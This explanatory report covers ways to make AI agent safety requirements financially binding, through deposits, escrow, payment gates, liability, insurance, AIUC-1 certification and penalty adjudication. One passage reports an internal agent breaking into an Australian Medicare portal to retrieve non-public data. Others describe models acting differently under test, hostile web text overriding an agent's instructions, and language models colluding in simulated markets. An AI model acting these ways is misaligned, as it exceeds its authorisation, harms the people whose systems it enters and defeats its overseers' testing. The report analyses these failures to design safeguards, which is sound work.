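# Making AI Safety Requirements Financially Binding: Deposits, Liability, Insurance and Payment Controls

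## What makes a safety requirement financially binding

A safety requirement for an AI agent is a stated condition on how a company builds, tests, limits or monitors the agent, or on what the agent may do. Examples are "ask a person before spending more than $500" and "pass an outside security test before release". A requirement is financially binding when breaking it costs somebody money, or when a payment is held until somebody meets it. Most of the instruments for doing this are old. Building contractors post performance bonds, online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the parcel arrives, and doctors carry malpractice insurance. The use of these instruments on AI agents is recent, and much of it is still limited to proposals and simulations.

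### Agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling other software, running code, sending messages and, increasingly, paying for things. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that change production code, file taxes, answer customers and trade currencies. In each case the user has to hand over something valuable, such as funds or passwords, before anyone can check the result. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but when an agent buys the wrong thing, the money is spent before the user can check the purchase.

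An agent's actions involve several parties. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the agent and can change its instructions or switch it off. The user is the person or business the agent acts for. A payment company moves the money, and an insurer may have agreed to pay for certain losses. One company can have more than one of these roles. For example, a retailer that runs an agent to restock its own shelves is both operator and user.

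A safety requirement can be just a promise, such as a developer's announcement that it will test every model for a month before release. The developer can break this promise at little cost, and may have a strong financial reason to do so when a rival is about to release a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the race for market share among the forces that distort safety decisions at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

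The operator can also write the requirement into the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model reads before it starts. The agent will probably comply most of the time. But the operator can delete the instruction, the model's output is partly random, and hostile text on a seller's web page can cause the agent to disregard it. Hua and colleagues argue that, because of this randomness, no training procedure can rule out failure. The weakness matters most when somebody profits from the failure, such as an operator that earns a commission on every sale. Neither the promise nor the prompt imposes a loss to offset that profit.

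### Four ways for money to bind

Suppose a dental practice hires an AI purchasing agent from a small software firm, the operator. The contract forbids any order above $500 without the practice manager's approval. The agent finds a bulk discount and orders $3,000 worth of gloves. The practice needed only $500 worth and the supplier refuses returns, so the practice loses $2,500.

A forfeitable deposit can make the requirement financially binding. Before the agent places its first order, the operator locks up a $5,000 deposit (called a "stake" in cryptocurrency). An adjudicator, which might be a court, an arbitrator, an auditor or a program, decides whether someone broke the requirement. Here it reads the order log and finds no approval, so the practice receives $2,500 from the deposit. A deposit that secures one particular job is called collateral.

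Withholding takes two forms, escrow and payment gates. In escrow, a third party holds a payment until agreed conditions are met. If the operator's $300 monthly fee is in escrow, the glove order costs the operator that fee, but the practice still has $2,500 worth of gloves it cannot use. A payment gate blocks any charge that lacks a record of approval. The card company finds no approval for the glove order and declines the charge, so the practice never incurs the loss.

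With liability, the operator owes money only after harm has occurred. The order goes through, the practice bears the loss, and the practice then claims $2,500 from the operator. Under strict liability, the operator owes the money because its agent caused the harm. Under negligence, the operator owes the money only if it failed to take reasonable care, for instance by never testing the approval step.

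Insurance charges operators for the risk of a breach before one happens. An underwriter, the party that takes on a risk for a fee, might estimate that operators with a tested approval step cause one such loss a year for every hundred customers, and operators without one cause four. The expected losses are then $25 and $100 per customer, and the premium adds the underwriter's costs and profit. An operator without a tested step therefore pays $75 more per customer. This works only if the underwriter can tell which operators have tested the step. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and testing doesn't lower it. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that a party takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. Trout lists the usual countermeasures, such as deductibles, monitoring, and refusing claims from clients who violated the policy's terms.

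### The deterrence condition

A forfeited deposit or a damages award arrives only if somebody notices the breach and proves it. The arithmetic for penalties of that kind comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, set aside theories of criminal character and treated the offender as an ordinary decision-maker. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Put in money, for someone who cares only about the average outcome, a requirement holds when

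$$p \times f \ge g$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a breach ends in a penalty. Becker measured it as convictions divided by all offences, so it covers detection, identification and proof. The penalty $f$ is what the offender actually pays, which may be less than the sum in the contract. A $1,000 penalty imposed one time in ten has the same expected cost as a certain $100 penalty. The gain $g$ is what the offender gets from breaching rather than complying, such as a commission, a month of testing saved, or the saved wages of the person who would have approved the orders.

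In this simple form, doubling the chance of conviction has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In Becker's fuller version, people who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, while people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction. He cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which on his theory means that those offenders preferred risk. It is doubtful that software companies resemble them. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, but also describes the founders of AI companies as overconfident, and an overconfident founder underestimates $p$.

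Becker also concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a huge fine. Catching offenders takes inspectors and courts, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. The policy stops working once the fine exceeds what the offender owns, which for a small operator happens at a fairly low fine.

The condition compares the penalty with the offender's gain, whereas much of the literature bases the penalty on the victim's harm. *Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) gives the standard formula, in which the best fine for harm $h$ is $h/p$, where $p$ is the probability of being fined, so that the expected fine equals the harm. An actor who faces that fine will still commit the breach when the gain is larger than the harm. This is deliberate, because the fine is meant to work as a price. To prohibit the breach outright, a designer has to base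 the penalty on the largest gain an operator could plausibly make.

### Where the condition fails

If nobody reads the order log, $p$ is zero and the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Polinsky and Shavell show that an adjudicator's errors also weaken deterrence. Wrongly clearing the guilty lowers the expected penalty for breaking the rule, and wrongly charging the innocent raises the expected penalty for obeying it. If these errors occur at rates $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_C$, the left side of the condition shrinks to $(1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C)\,p f$. An adjudicator who makes each mistake one time in ten leaves the penalty with 80 percent of its deterrent effect.

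The penalty also fails when the offender cannot pay it. A party is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that this is common among firms as well as individuals, since even a small firm's product can cause many deaths. An operator with $100,000 that could do $1 million of harm will take care as if the harm were $100,000. It also has little reason to insure. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover is paying mostly to cover $90,000 of losses that he would never have borne himself.

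Sometimes no one can be found to pay for the harm. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this "disappearing defendant" from the judgment-proof one, who lacks the assets to pay. The distinction matters for agents because the remedies differ. An anonymous operator may be rich, but if it can drop a tainted account and open another under a new name, it keeps both the gain and its assets. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

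The remaining failure is specific to software. Becker's offender compares costs and benefits, but the purchasing agent has no money of its own to lose and need not treat a fine as a cost. Nobody decided to order those gloves the way someone decides to evade tax, so the economics of accidents fits breaches like this one better than the economics of crime. The operator chooses how much to spend on care, $x$, which lowers the probability of an accident, $p(x)$. An operator that will have to pay for the harm, $h$, chooses the $x$ that minimizes $x + p(x)h$.

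In the glove example, suppose the approval step costs $50 a year per customer and cuts the yearly chance of a $2,500 loss from 4 percent to 1 percent. This reduces expected losses by $75 a year, so an operator that always pays for its agent's mistakes will install the step. An operator that expects to pay only half the time would save $37.50, less than the step costs, so it will leave the step out. The penalty can work only by influencing the person who can change the agent.

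### Preventing a breach or penalising it

A payment gate avoids most of these difficulties because it acts before the breach. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorts legal controls by whether they apply before an act, after it whether or not it did harm, or only after harm. A fence around a reservoir, his example of the first kind, makes sense where polluters are hard to catch.

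Whether to penalise acts or harm depends largely on the offender's assets. In Shavell's example, an act gains the offender 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law penalises only the harm, it deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because 10 percent of 500 is 50. If the law penalises the act itself with certainty, assets of 50 are enough. By this reasoning, if an operator forfeits a deposit for running an agent without its approval step, even when no bad order follows, the deposit can be far smaller than the damage it guards against. The scheme must then be able to detect the missing step, which may be harder than noticing a bad order.

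Prevention has its own costs. It requires someone to know in advance which acts to block, and a $500 cap also stops the $3,000 order that the practice would have welcomed. Steven Shavell, whose work runs through this whole field, made the standard comparison in two papers that journals published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the working-paper version of one of them, names four considerations:

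- whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk;
- whether the parties could pay for the harm in full;
- whether they would face a lawsuit at all;
- what each system costs to run.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) compares liability with regulation when each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the distribution of potential harm across all parties. The regulator must therefore set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each party match its precautions to its own risk, but the incentive is too weak whenever a party might escape suit or lacks the assets to pay.

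In the model, combining liability and regulation is usually best. The regulator can set a lower minimum than it would without liability, because the threat of damages leads the riskier parties to exceed it. However, liability alone is enough when lawsuits are certain and parties have ample assets, and it adds nothing to regulation when suits are very unlikely or assets are very small.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that every party obeys the standard as a condition of being in business, which is a strong assumption for AI agents. A payment gate comes close to meeting it because orders without approval do not go through, but a rule that an inspector checks once a year does not. It is also unclear who has the better information. An operator sees its own logs and a developer may see failures across many customers, while a public agency sees only what reaches it. The case for a standard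 is stronger in an extension of the model where the regulator knows of a danger that the parties underestimate.

Deposits and compulsory insurance fill a gap in liability by providing money for damages that a judgment-proof operator could not otherwise pay. Shavell's survey of accident law mentions bonds and compulsory insurance for this purpose. It also describes "gatekeepers", such as a lender that withholds funds or an architect who will not certify a hotel as safe. A payment company that refuses to serve an AI agent that lacks an approval step would play a similar role.

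Who should enforce a requirement depends mainly on who knows about the breach. Polinsky and Shavell argue that victims who know who harmed them have a reason to sue, so the state doesn't have to pay investigators to find the responsible party. The dental practice finds the glove order on its card statement and knows whom to call. Patients whose records leak from one of a dozen agents that handled them may not know that a leak occurred, let alone which agent caused it. Polinsky and Shavell see a need for public investigators when victims lack this information, as with many environmental and safety violations. Private deposits and escrow are also limited because they rest on contracts and protect only the people named in them.

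### Which instruments exist today

Courts already use liability rules to award damages for accidents and broken contracts, whether or not software was involved, but how these rules apply to agents is less settled. Spending limits on payment cards are also routine, and a simple payment gate needs little more. However, Hua and colleagues report that in most current deployments the user pays the agent's fee in advance and then bears the remaining risk.

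Escrow for agents exists on a small scale. Virtuals Protocol, a cryptocurrency project, has an Agent Commerce Protocol that handles transactions through a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out money under fixed rules. The protocol includes a step for evaluating the work. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol gives shopping agents, merchants and payment providers a standard way to communicate, but it does not price risk or specify who bears a loss.

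Collateral and underwriting for individual agent jobs are closer to a proposal than an established practice. Hua and colleagues have published a specification, the Agentic Risk Standard, with open-source code, but their evidence for it comes from a simulation. Some of them work for t54.ai and Virtuals, which have a stake in agent payments, so outside tests would be useful.

Professional liability insurance is common among doctors and lawyers. Trout proposes legally requiring frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophe. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the research. Insurance policies typically exclude losses on that scale. Trout wants a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, to cover them, but he thinks one is unlikely to form without a government mandate.

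## Writing a requirement that can be checked, and deciding when it was broken

"The agent must be safe" is too vague to carry a penalty, because after a loss the operator and the customer will each interpret "safe" in the way that suits them. Before money can depend on a requirement, the parties have to settle which system it covers, what that system must or must not do, what counts as evidence, who judges the evidence and what a breach costs. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) reduces such a contract to six parts: a task, a set of conditions that a machine can verify, a function that returns pass or fail, a minimum certification level for the agent, a reward and a penalty. In Baxi's proposal, agents can earn money only from tasks that fit this form, which rules out open-ended creative work and exploratory research. Many customers will want agents for that kind of work,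 so some contracts will need conditions that a person must judge.

### One duty in three forms

Suppose the dental practice wants its purchasing agent to "handle the practice's money safely". The contract can turn this duty into a condition on what the operator does, on the agent's measured behaviour, or on outcomes.

| Condition on | Possible wording | What checking takes | How to game it | What it misses |
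|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | The operator keeps an approval step on every order above $500, logs all orders and hires an outside tester every three months | An auditor who reads settings and records | Install the step, then train staff to click "approve" | A step that exists but does not work |
| Measured behaviour | An outside tester tries 300 times to trigger an unapproved order above $500, and no attempt succeeds | A skilled tester with access to the working agent | Tune the agent to known test cases, or retake the test until it passes | Situations that the tester did not think of |
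| Outcome | No order above $500 reaches a supplier without the manager's recorded approval | A comparison of the card statement with the approvals | Split a $3,000 order into six orders of $500 | Near misses, and harm that leaves no trace on the statement |

Practice conditions are the easiest to prove, because an auditor can see whether a setting is on. An auditor can also find a missing approval step before it causes a loss, so by Shavell's reasoning the deposit can be smaller. But operators may produce paperwork and little else. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a summary of a certification scheme for agents, lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse. Read literally, this would let an operator comply by documenting guardrails without implementing them.

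A test comes closer to what the agent does, but an agent that sometimes fails can still pass by chance. An agent that lets through one unauthorised order in a hundred has a 5 percent chance of blocking 300 attempts in a row, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. If the operator can run the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 40 percent, so the contract should count every run. The tester should also keep the test cases secret. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

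The length of the test prompt can also affect the result. Baxi's earlier experiments measured how well nine leading models followed instructions at five levels of text compression. Violations peaked at a middle level, about 27 words, so a tester who tried only the longest and shortest prompts would have missed the worst results. Baxi's scheme uses the agent's lowest score across all five levels.

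The outcome condition is closest to what the practice cares about, and the practice's card statement supplies most of the evidence for free. But it takes a long time to tell careful operators from careless ones this way. In the insurance example above, operators with a tested approval step have one loss a year per hundred customers, and those without one have four. At those rates, an operator with 50 customers has a 61 percent chance of a year without any loss if it has a tested step, and a 13 percent chance if it doesn't. A single year without losses, or a single bad order, is therefore only weak evidence of how careful an operator is.

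The outcome wording is probably the best basis for a penalty when the victim can see the breach, as with the glove order. The other two forms matter more for hidden harms, such as leaked patient records.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

A dental practice cannot run 300 attacks on its supplier's software, so it may ask for a certificate from someone who has. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the startup where Trout works, launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

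The controls include both practices and tests. One mandatory control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, covers tool calls, meaning an agent's use of other software, such as a payment system. It requires companies to appoint outside experts at least every three months to check whether the agent will take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or make decisions beyond its remit.

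AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. As evidence, the company shows its list of permitted tools, its transaction limits and its records of tool calls, and a tester then attempts unauthorised actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional, supplemental control. A certified purchasing agent may therefore have no approval step, so if the practice wants one at $500, it has to write that into its own contract.

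Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). After the company and its assessors agree which agents to cover, AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the company close them. AIUC then runs adversarial tests on the agent for problems such as data leaks and unsafe tool calls, and the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, adds that auditors read production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts. BSI, the British standards organisation, also offers the audit of operational controls. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, and the holder must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep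 it.

AIUC-1 certification is much stronger than a promise, but it has two weaknesses as a trigger for payment. The first is scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its systems to certify, with which tools and data. A buyer who reads "certified" on a web page may be using a configuration other than the certified one.

The other problem is conflicts of interest. The vendor chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for the vendor's repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Schellman, AIUC also coaches companies before testing them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high.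 Schellman responds to such concerns by stressing that it only assesses and does not consult. That removes one conflict, but Schellman's clients can still hire a different auditor.

AIUC's founders answer that AIUC, as the insurer, would bear the losses on certified agents. This is somewhat persuasive for agents that AIUC insures, up to the limit of each policy. It is much less persuasive for a certified agent whose operator buys no insurance, and AIUC's exposure to losses gives the outside auditor no reason to be strict.

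The deterrence condition can require a large penalty for lenient auditors. Suppose a client pays $40,000 a year and will stay for five years if the auditor is lenient, so leniency is worth $200,000. If a second auditor re-checks enough files to expose one lenient report in twenty, the penalty has to reach $4 million to offset that gain. Reducing the gain is easier. If the scheme assigns auditors at random and pays them from a common fund, a lenient auditor wins no extra business, and a modest penalty is enough.

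### When the certificate no longer fits the agent

An annual certificate describes the agent as it was when the auditor examined it. Developers release new models several times a year, and an operator can rewrite a prompt in a minute. If tests are run every three months, a change made at a random time goes untested for six or seven weeks on average, and for three months at most.

Baxi proposes tying the certificate to one version of the model. The scheme stores a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If the hash no longer matches, the certificate is void until the agent passes again. This detects a new model but not a new prompt, a new payment tool or a higher spending limit, since none of those changes the model's files. AIUC's submission proposes re-testing after a much wider range of changes, including changes to prompts, data sources, tools,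 permissions, approval thresholds, memory, monitoring and the number or type of customers. AIUC prefers a targeted re-test, which costs less, where the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. For example, a new spending limit on the purchasing agent would mainly require repeating the unauthorised-order test.

An operator that rents its model from a developer may lose a deposit over a change to the model that it didn't know about. Its contract should therefore require the developer to give notice of updates.

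Baxi also makes certified scores fade with age. If an agent earned the score $\hat{R}$ at its last certification, its usable score after a time $\Delta t$ is

$$R_{\text{eff}} = e^{-\lambda \Delta t}\,\hat{R}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed of the decline. An agent with a score of 0.90 and a decline of 1 percent a week drops below a threshold of 0.80 after about 12 weeks, and then has to take the tests again. Baxi describes the decline as slow at first and faster later, but an exponential curve falls fastest at the start. The formula also contains no measurement of the agent, so $\lambda$ is a guess about how quickly old results go stale. Random re-audits, which the scheme also uses, do measure it. The chance of one rises with the time since the last audit, and an agent that fails loses its permissions at once.

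Re-testing helps only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An operator could similarly switch on a stricter prompt while the tester is connected. A language model may also detect signs of a test and behave more cautiously without anyone having planned it.

Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently in announced tests by making some attempts through ordinary customer accounts, at times the operator does not know. Suppose 300 announced attempts produce no unauthorised orders, and 300 disguised attempts produce six. If the agent behaved the same way in both settings, there would be only about a 1 in 65 chance that all six failures fell in the disguised group. That would be good reason to distrust the announced test, though it would not show whether the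 operator or the model caused the difference. The cause may not matter for penalising the operator, provided the contract bases the penalty on the disguised result. A very capable model might recognise the disguised attempts too, in which case the remaining evidence is the record of what the agent did with real orders.

### From accusation to appeal

A dispute over the glove order would begin with those records. AIUC recommends keeping the agent's inputs and outputs, each tool call with its result, the permissions the agent used, and every human approval or override. It warns against relying on the model's written reasoning, because the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the action. If the order log shows no approval, written reasoning that describes the order as approved adds very little evidence.

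The operator usually keeps these logs and also has a reason to edit them. It can reassure the customer by sending a hash of each entry to an outside party as the action happens, so that any later change can be detected. The contract should also count a missing log against the operator. Otherwise, the practice may have to prove its case from records that only the operator holds, and the operator could win by deleting them.

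Next, the practice makes an accusation that names the clause, the order and the sum. The holder of the operator's $5,000 deposit freezes $2,500 of it so that the money is still there when the dispute ends. The operator then has time to reply, perhaps ten days. It might show that the practice manager approved the order by email, or that somebody at the practice raised the limit to $5,000 and forgot.

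The adjudicator then decides, and gives reasons that identify the record the decision is based on. Reasons make an appeal possible because the loser can point to a particular mistake. The appeal should go to someone else, within a fixed time, and the money should stay frozen until the appeal is over. Each stage adds delay and cost. A shorter process suits a scheme with thousands of $50 disputes, which may let the parties skip the appeal.

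### Who decides

A court can order an unwilling operator to hand over its logs, and can seize assets that the operator never pledged. Judges are used to applying open-ended standards such as "reasonable care". But a $2,500 claim may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer, and an operator in another country may ignore the judgment. An arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties accept in their contract, is usually faster than a court and can be a specialist in software, but the parties normally give up most of their rights of appeal. An arbitrator who depends on one large operator for appointments has the same conflict of interest as an auditor who depends on one large client.

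A program is the cheapest way to decide whether a requirement was broken. It can check each order against a list of approvals in a fraction of a second and release or withhold money based on the result. But it relies on the data it receives, so a forged approval will pass, and it cannot handle an excuse that its author did not foresee.

Some designs give such questions to a panel whose members put up deposits and lose money for bad votes. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to check the reasoning of language models. It splits a model's reasoning into segments and sends each one to several auditors, which may be programs, other language models or people. No auditor sees the whole text, which protects the developer's trade secrets. Each auditor first submits a scrambled version of its vote and reveals the vote later, so that auditors can't copy each other. A segment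 passes if enough votes support it, and a weighted count of segments decides the final result.

An auditor who votes correctly earns a reward $R$. One who votes wrongly risks a forfeiture $P$, which the system imposes with probability $p_{\text{slash}}$. For an honest auditor who makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$, the average pay-off per segment is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R \;-\; \varepsilon\, p_{\text{slash}}\, P$$

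In an example from Huang and colleagues, an auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and has a one-half probability of forfeiting 8 for a wrong one. An honest auditor who errs 30 percent of the time earns an average of $0.7 \times 6 - 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 3.0$, while a malicious auditor who always votes wrongly averages $-0.5 \times 8 = -4.0$. One half is the highest forfeiture probability in the example. It falls to 0.2 for auditors with a perfect record, so honest auditors with good reputations earn somewhat more than 3.0. Over a day of 1,440 segments, Huang and colleagues put the chance that an honest auditor fails to make a profit below $10^{-80}$.

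That small figure depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that the votes are independent, although auditors who use the same language model will tend to make the same mistakes. The second is that the system knows which votes are correct. Huang and colleagues ran one of their experiments on 200 reasoning samples that came with the right answers marked. In a real dispute the right answers aren't marked, and the obvious substitute is the majority's verdict.

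Replacing the answer key with a majority vote changes the price of a bribe. With an answer key, a corrupt voter gives up 3.0 and loses another 4.0, so a briber must pay more than 7 per vote. If the majority decides which verdict is correct, three bribed members of a five-person panel make the false verdict official. They each collect the reward of 6, and the two honest members pay the penalties. The briber mainly has to convince each of the three that the other two have agreed.

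Honest panels also make mistakes. In one illustration, Huang and colleagues assume that 10 percent of human auditors are malicious and that the rest err 30 percent of the time, so a given vote is right 63 percent of the time. A simple majority of five such auditors would be right about 73 percent of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 85 percent. TRUST gets much better results over a whole reasoning trace by combining many segments and giving the mechanical ones to programs. A dispute over one glove order raises only one question, so there are no segments to combine. If the five-person panel errs equally in both directions, the penalty keeps less than half of its deterrent effect under the Polinsky and Shavell formula.

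Panels of this kind already settle bets. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, sends contested outcomes to a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens staked, and voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake. In March 2025, about $7 million in bets depended on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The token holders voted yes, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Bettors accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but refused to give refunds.

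The bettors could use public news reports to contest the vote, but evidence about an agent's conduct often sits in private logs that most token holders will never read. A voter who has not seen the evidence can still avoid a penalty by guessing how the largest holders will vote and voting with them. If a scheme uses a panel at all, it would do better to pick members at random, give each one vote, show them the evidence and let a court or arbitrator hear any appeal.

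### What automatic penalties do to the innocent

Accusations often come from monitoring software, and most of the agents it checks will have done nothing wrong. Most of its accusations can therefore be false even if it wrongly flags few compliant agents. Suppose a program checks 10,000 agents, of which 100, or 1 percent, are in breach. If it detects 80 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant agents, it makes 80 true accusations and 99 false ones, and misses 20 breaches. About 55 percent of its accusations are false.

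If every accusation costs the operator a $5,000 deposit, the scheme takes $400,000 from operators in breach and $495,000 from compliant ones. The penalty still deters breaches. By the Polinsky and Shavell formula, it keeps 79 percent of its deterrent effect when checks miss 20 percent of breaches and wrongly accuse 1 percent of compliant operators. But compliant operators lose an average of $50 at each check. With monthly checks and independent errors, a fully compliant operator has an 11 percent chance of at least one false accusation in a year, which is a good reason to stay out of the scheme.

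The share of accusations that are false also rises as fewer agents break the requirement. If 10 percent of the agents were in breach, the same program would produce 800 true accusations and 90 false ones. If 0.1 percent were, it would produce 8 true accusations and about 100 false ones.

Human review fixes much of this at moderate cost, since reviewers look only at the 179 flagged agents. Suppose they judge nine cases in ten correctly, whether or not the agent was in breach. They uphold 72 of the true accusations and about 10 of the false ones, so 88 percent of the penalties now fall on operators in breach. The chance of catching a breach drops from 80 to 72 percent, so the penalty has to rise by about a ninth to compensate. The reviewers need evidence that the program did not use, such as the operator's reply, or they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

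A program can reasonably take steps that are easy to undo, such as freezing a deposit, pausing an agent or asking for an explanation. Automatic forfeiture makes sense only where false alarms are extremely rare. For example, a program that only checks whether an order carries a valid approval code might wrongly flag one compliant agent in 10,000, which would mean about one false accusation for every 80 true ones.

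### When the government hears months later

All of this assumes that an accusation arrives while the evidence and the money are still available. In 2026 the Australian government learned of a breach of one of its systems nearly three months after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data.

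OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

The direct harm seems to have been small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, described the data as aggregated medical statistics and said the agent saw no individual's records, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements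 for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate.

If a financial penalty had been in place, the 83-day delay would have weakened it mainly by lowering the chance that OpenAI paid at all. Paying later would have saved little, since at 10 percent interest a delay of 83 days reduces the cost of a fine by about 2 percent. But the documents give no sign that Services Australia knew of the breach before OpenAI's email, so until then the probability of a penalty depended almost entirely on the company that would have to pay it. Logs can also expire during such a delay, and deposits can be returned. If OpenAI had posted a deposit that was returned 60 days after each run, it would have recovered the money on 18 August.

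A certificate would probably not have helped either, because a vendor seeking AIUC-1 chooses which agents to submit, and this agent was internal, in training and evaluation. A duty only to keep logs would have achieved little, because OpenAI had records of the run but its staff had not yet found the breach in them.

A penalty can discourage reporting. Suppose outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a breach, and the fine is $1 million. The company would pay $100,000 on average if it stayed silent and the full $1 million if it reported. A company with a reputation to protect may report anyway, but a scheme shouldn't depend on that. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for a promptly reported breach is cut below $100,000, or the fine for a hidden one is raised above $10 million. The lower fine need not weaken deterrence, because a company that expected to hide its breaches already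 faced an average cost of only $100,000. If outsiders have no chance of finding the breach, no fine for concealment will make reporting cheaper than silence.

In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents. Like "safe", "rapidly" is too vague to check. The department's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. A limit of 72 hours from discovery would have required notice by about 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. But if the limit runs from discovery, a company benefits from not looking for breaches. A checkable version would require the developer to review its agents' logs every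 30 days and to notify a named office within 72 hours of finding unauthorised access. If the reviews worked, the government would hear of a breach within about 33 days of it happening.

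## Choosing whether the penalty falls on the agent or its operator

In the glove case, once an adjudicator has established a breach, the $2,500 penalty comes out of the operator's deposit. A designer could instead penalise the purchasing agent by cutting a budget it manages, lowering a score it is told to maximise, or suspending it for a week. That would be useful where nobody can find the operator, or where thousands of agents trade faster than any person can follow. But it works only if the agent behaves differently afterwards. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether language models do, and their results conflict.

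### Fines in simulated markets

The most encouraging result comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which put language models in charge of two competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered the price. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes. Earlier work found that models in this position tend to divide the market, with each firm leaving one product to its rival.

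The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against a copy of itself and against each of the others, with 90 runs under each of three regimes. Under the first, the models only had instructions to maximise long-run profit. The second added a written ban on collusion and market division. Under the third, a program monitored output and moved offending firms from a warning to fines and, in a few cases, suspension. The fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Each firm's prompt included its current status and, once it was paying penalties, the rate and the running total.

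Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised than independent competitors would. The average score was 3.1 with no rules, 3.0 with the written ban and 1.8 with fines. Severe collusion, a score of 4, occurred in 50 percent of runs with no rules, 44 percent with the ban and 5.6 percent with fines. Fines lowered the average in all six pairings. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

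The fines were probably large enough to satisfy the deterrence condition. In the earlier experiment that this one copied, one firm could make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and its rival's costs were reversed. By the standard formulas, each firm earns about $1,440 a round by competing and $1,800 by dividing the products, a gain of about $360. Even the lowest fine, 35 percent, would take $630 of the $1,800, so it removes the gain if it applies in at least 57 percent of collusive rounds.

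It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. The notices also advised firms to diversify across products, which is what the collusion score measures. A model that followed this advice and ignored the fines would have scored just as well. The written ban also named market division, but it gave firms no feedback on whether they were currently in breach. A fourth group of runs, with the notices but no deductions, would separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The monitoring program also checked for the same patterns as the score, so some firms may have stayed below its thresholds while keeping prices up.

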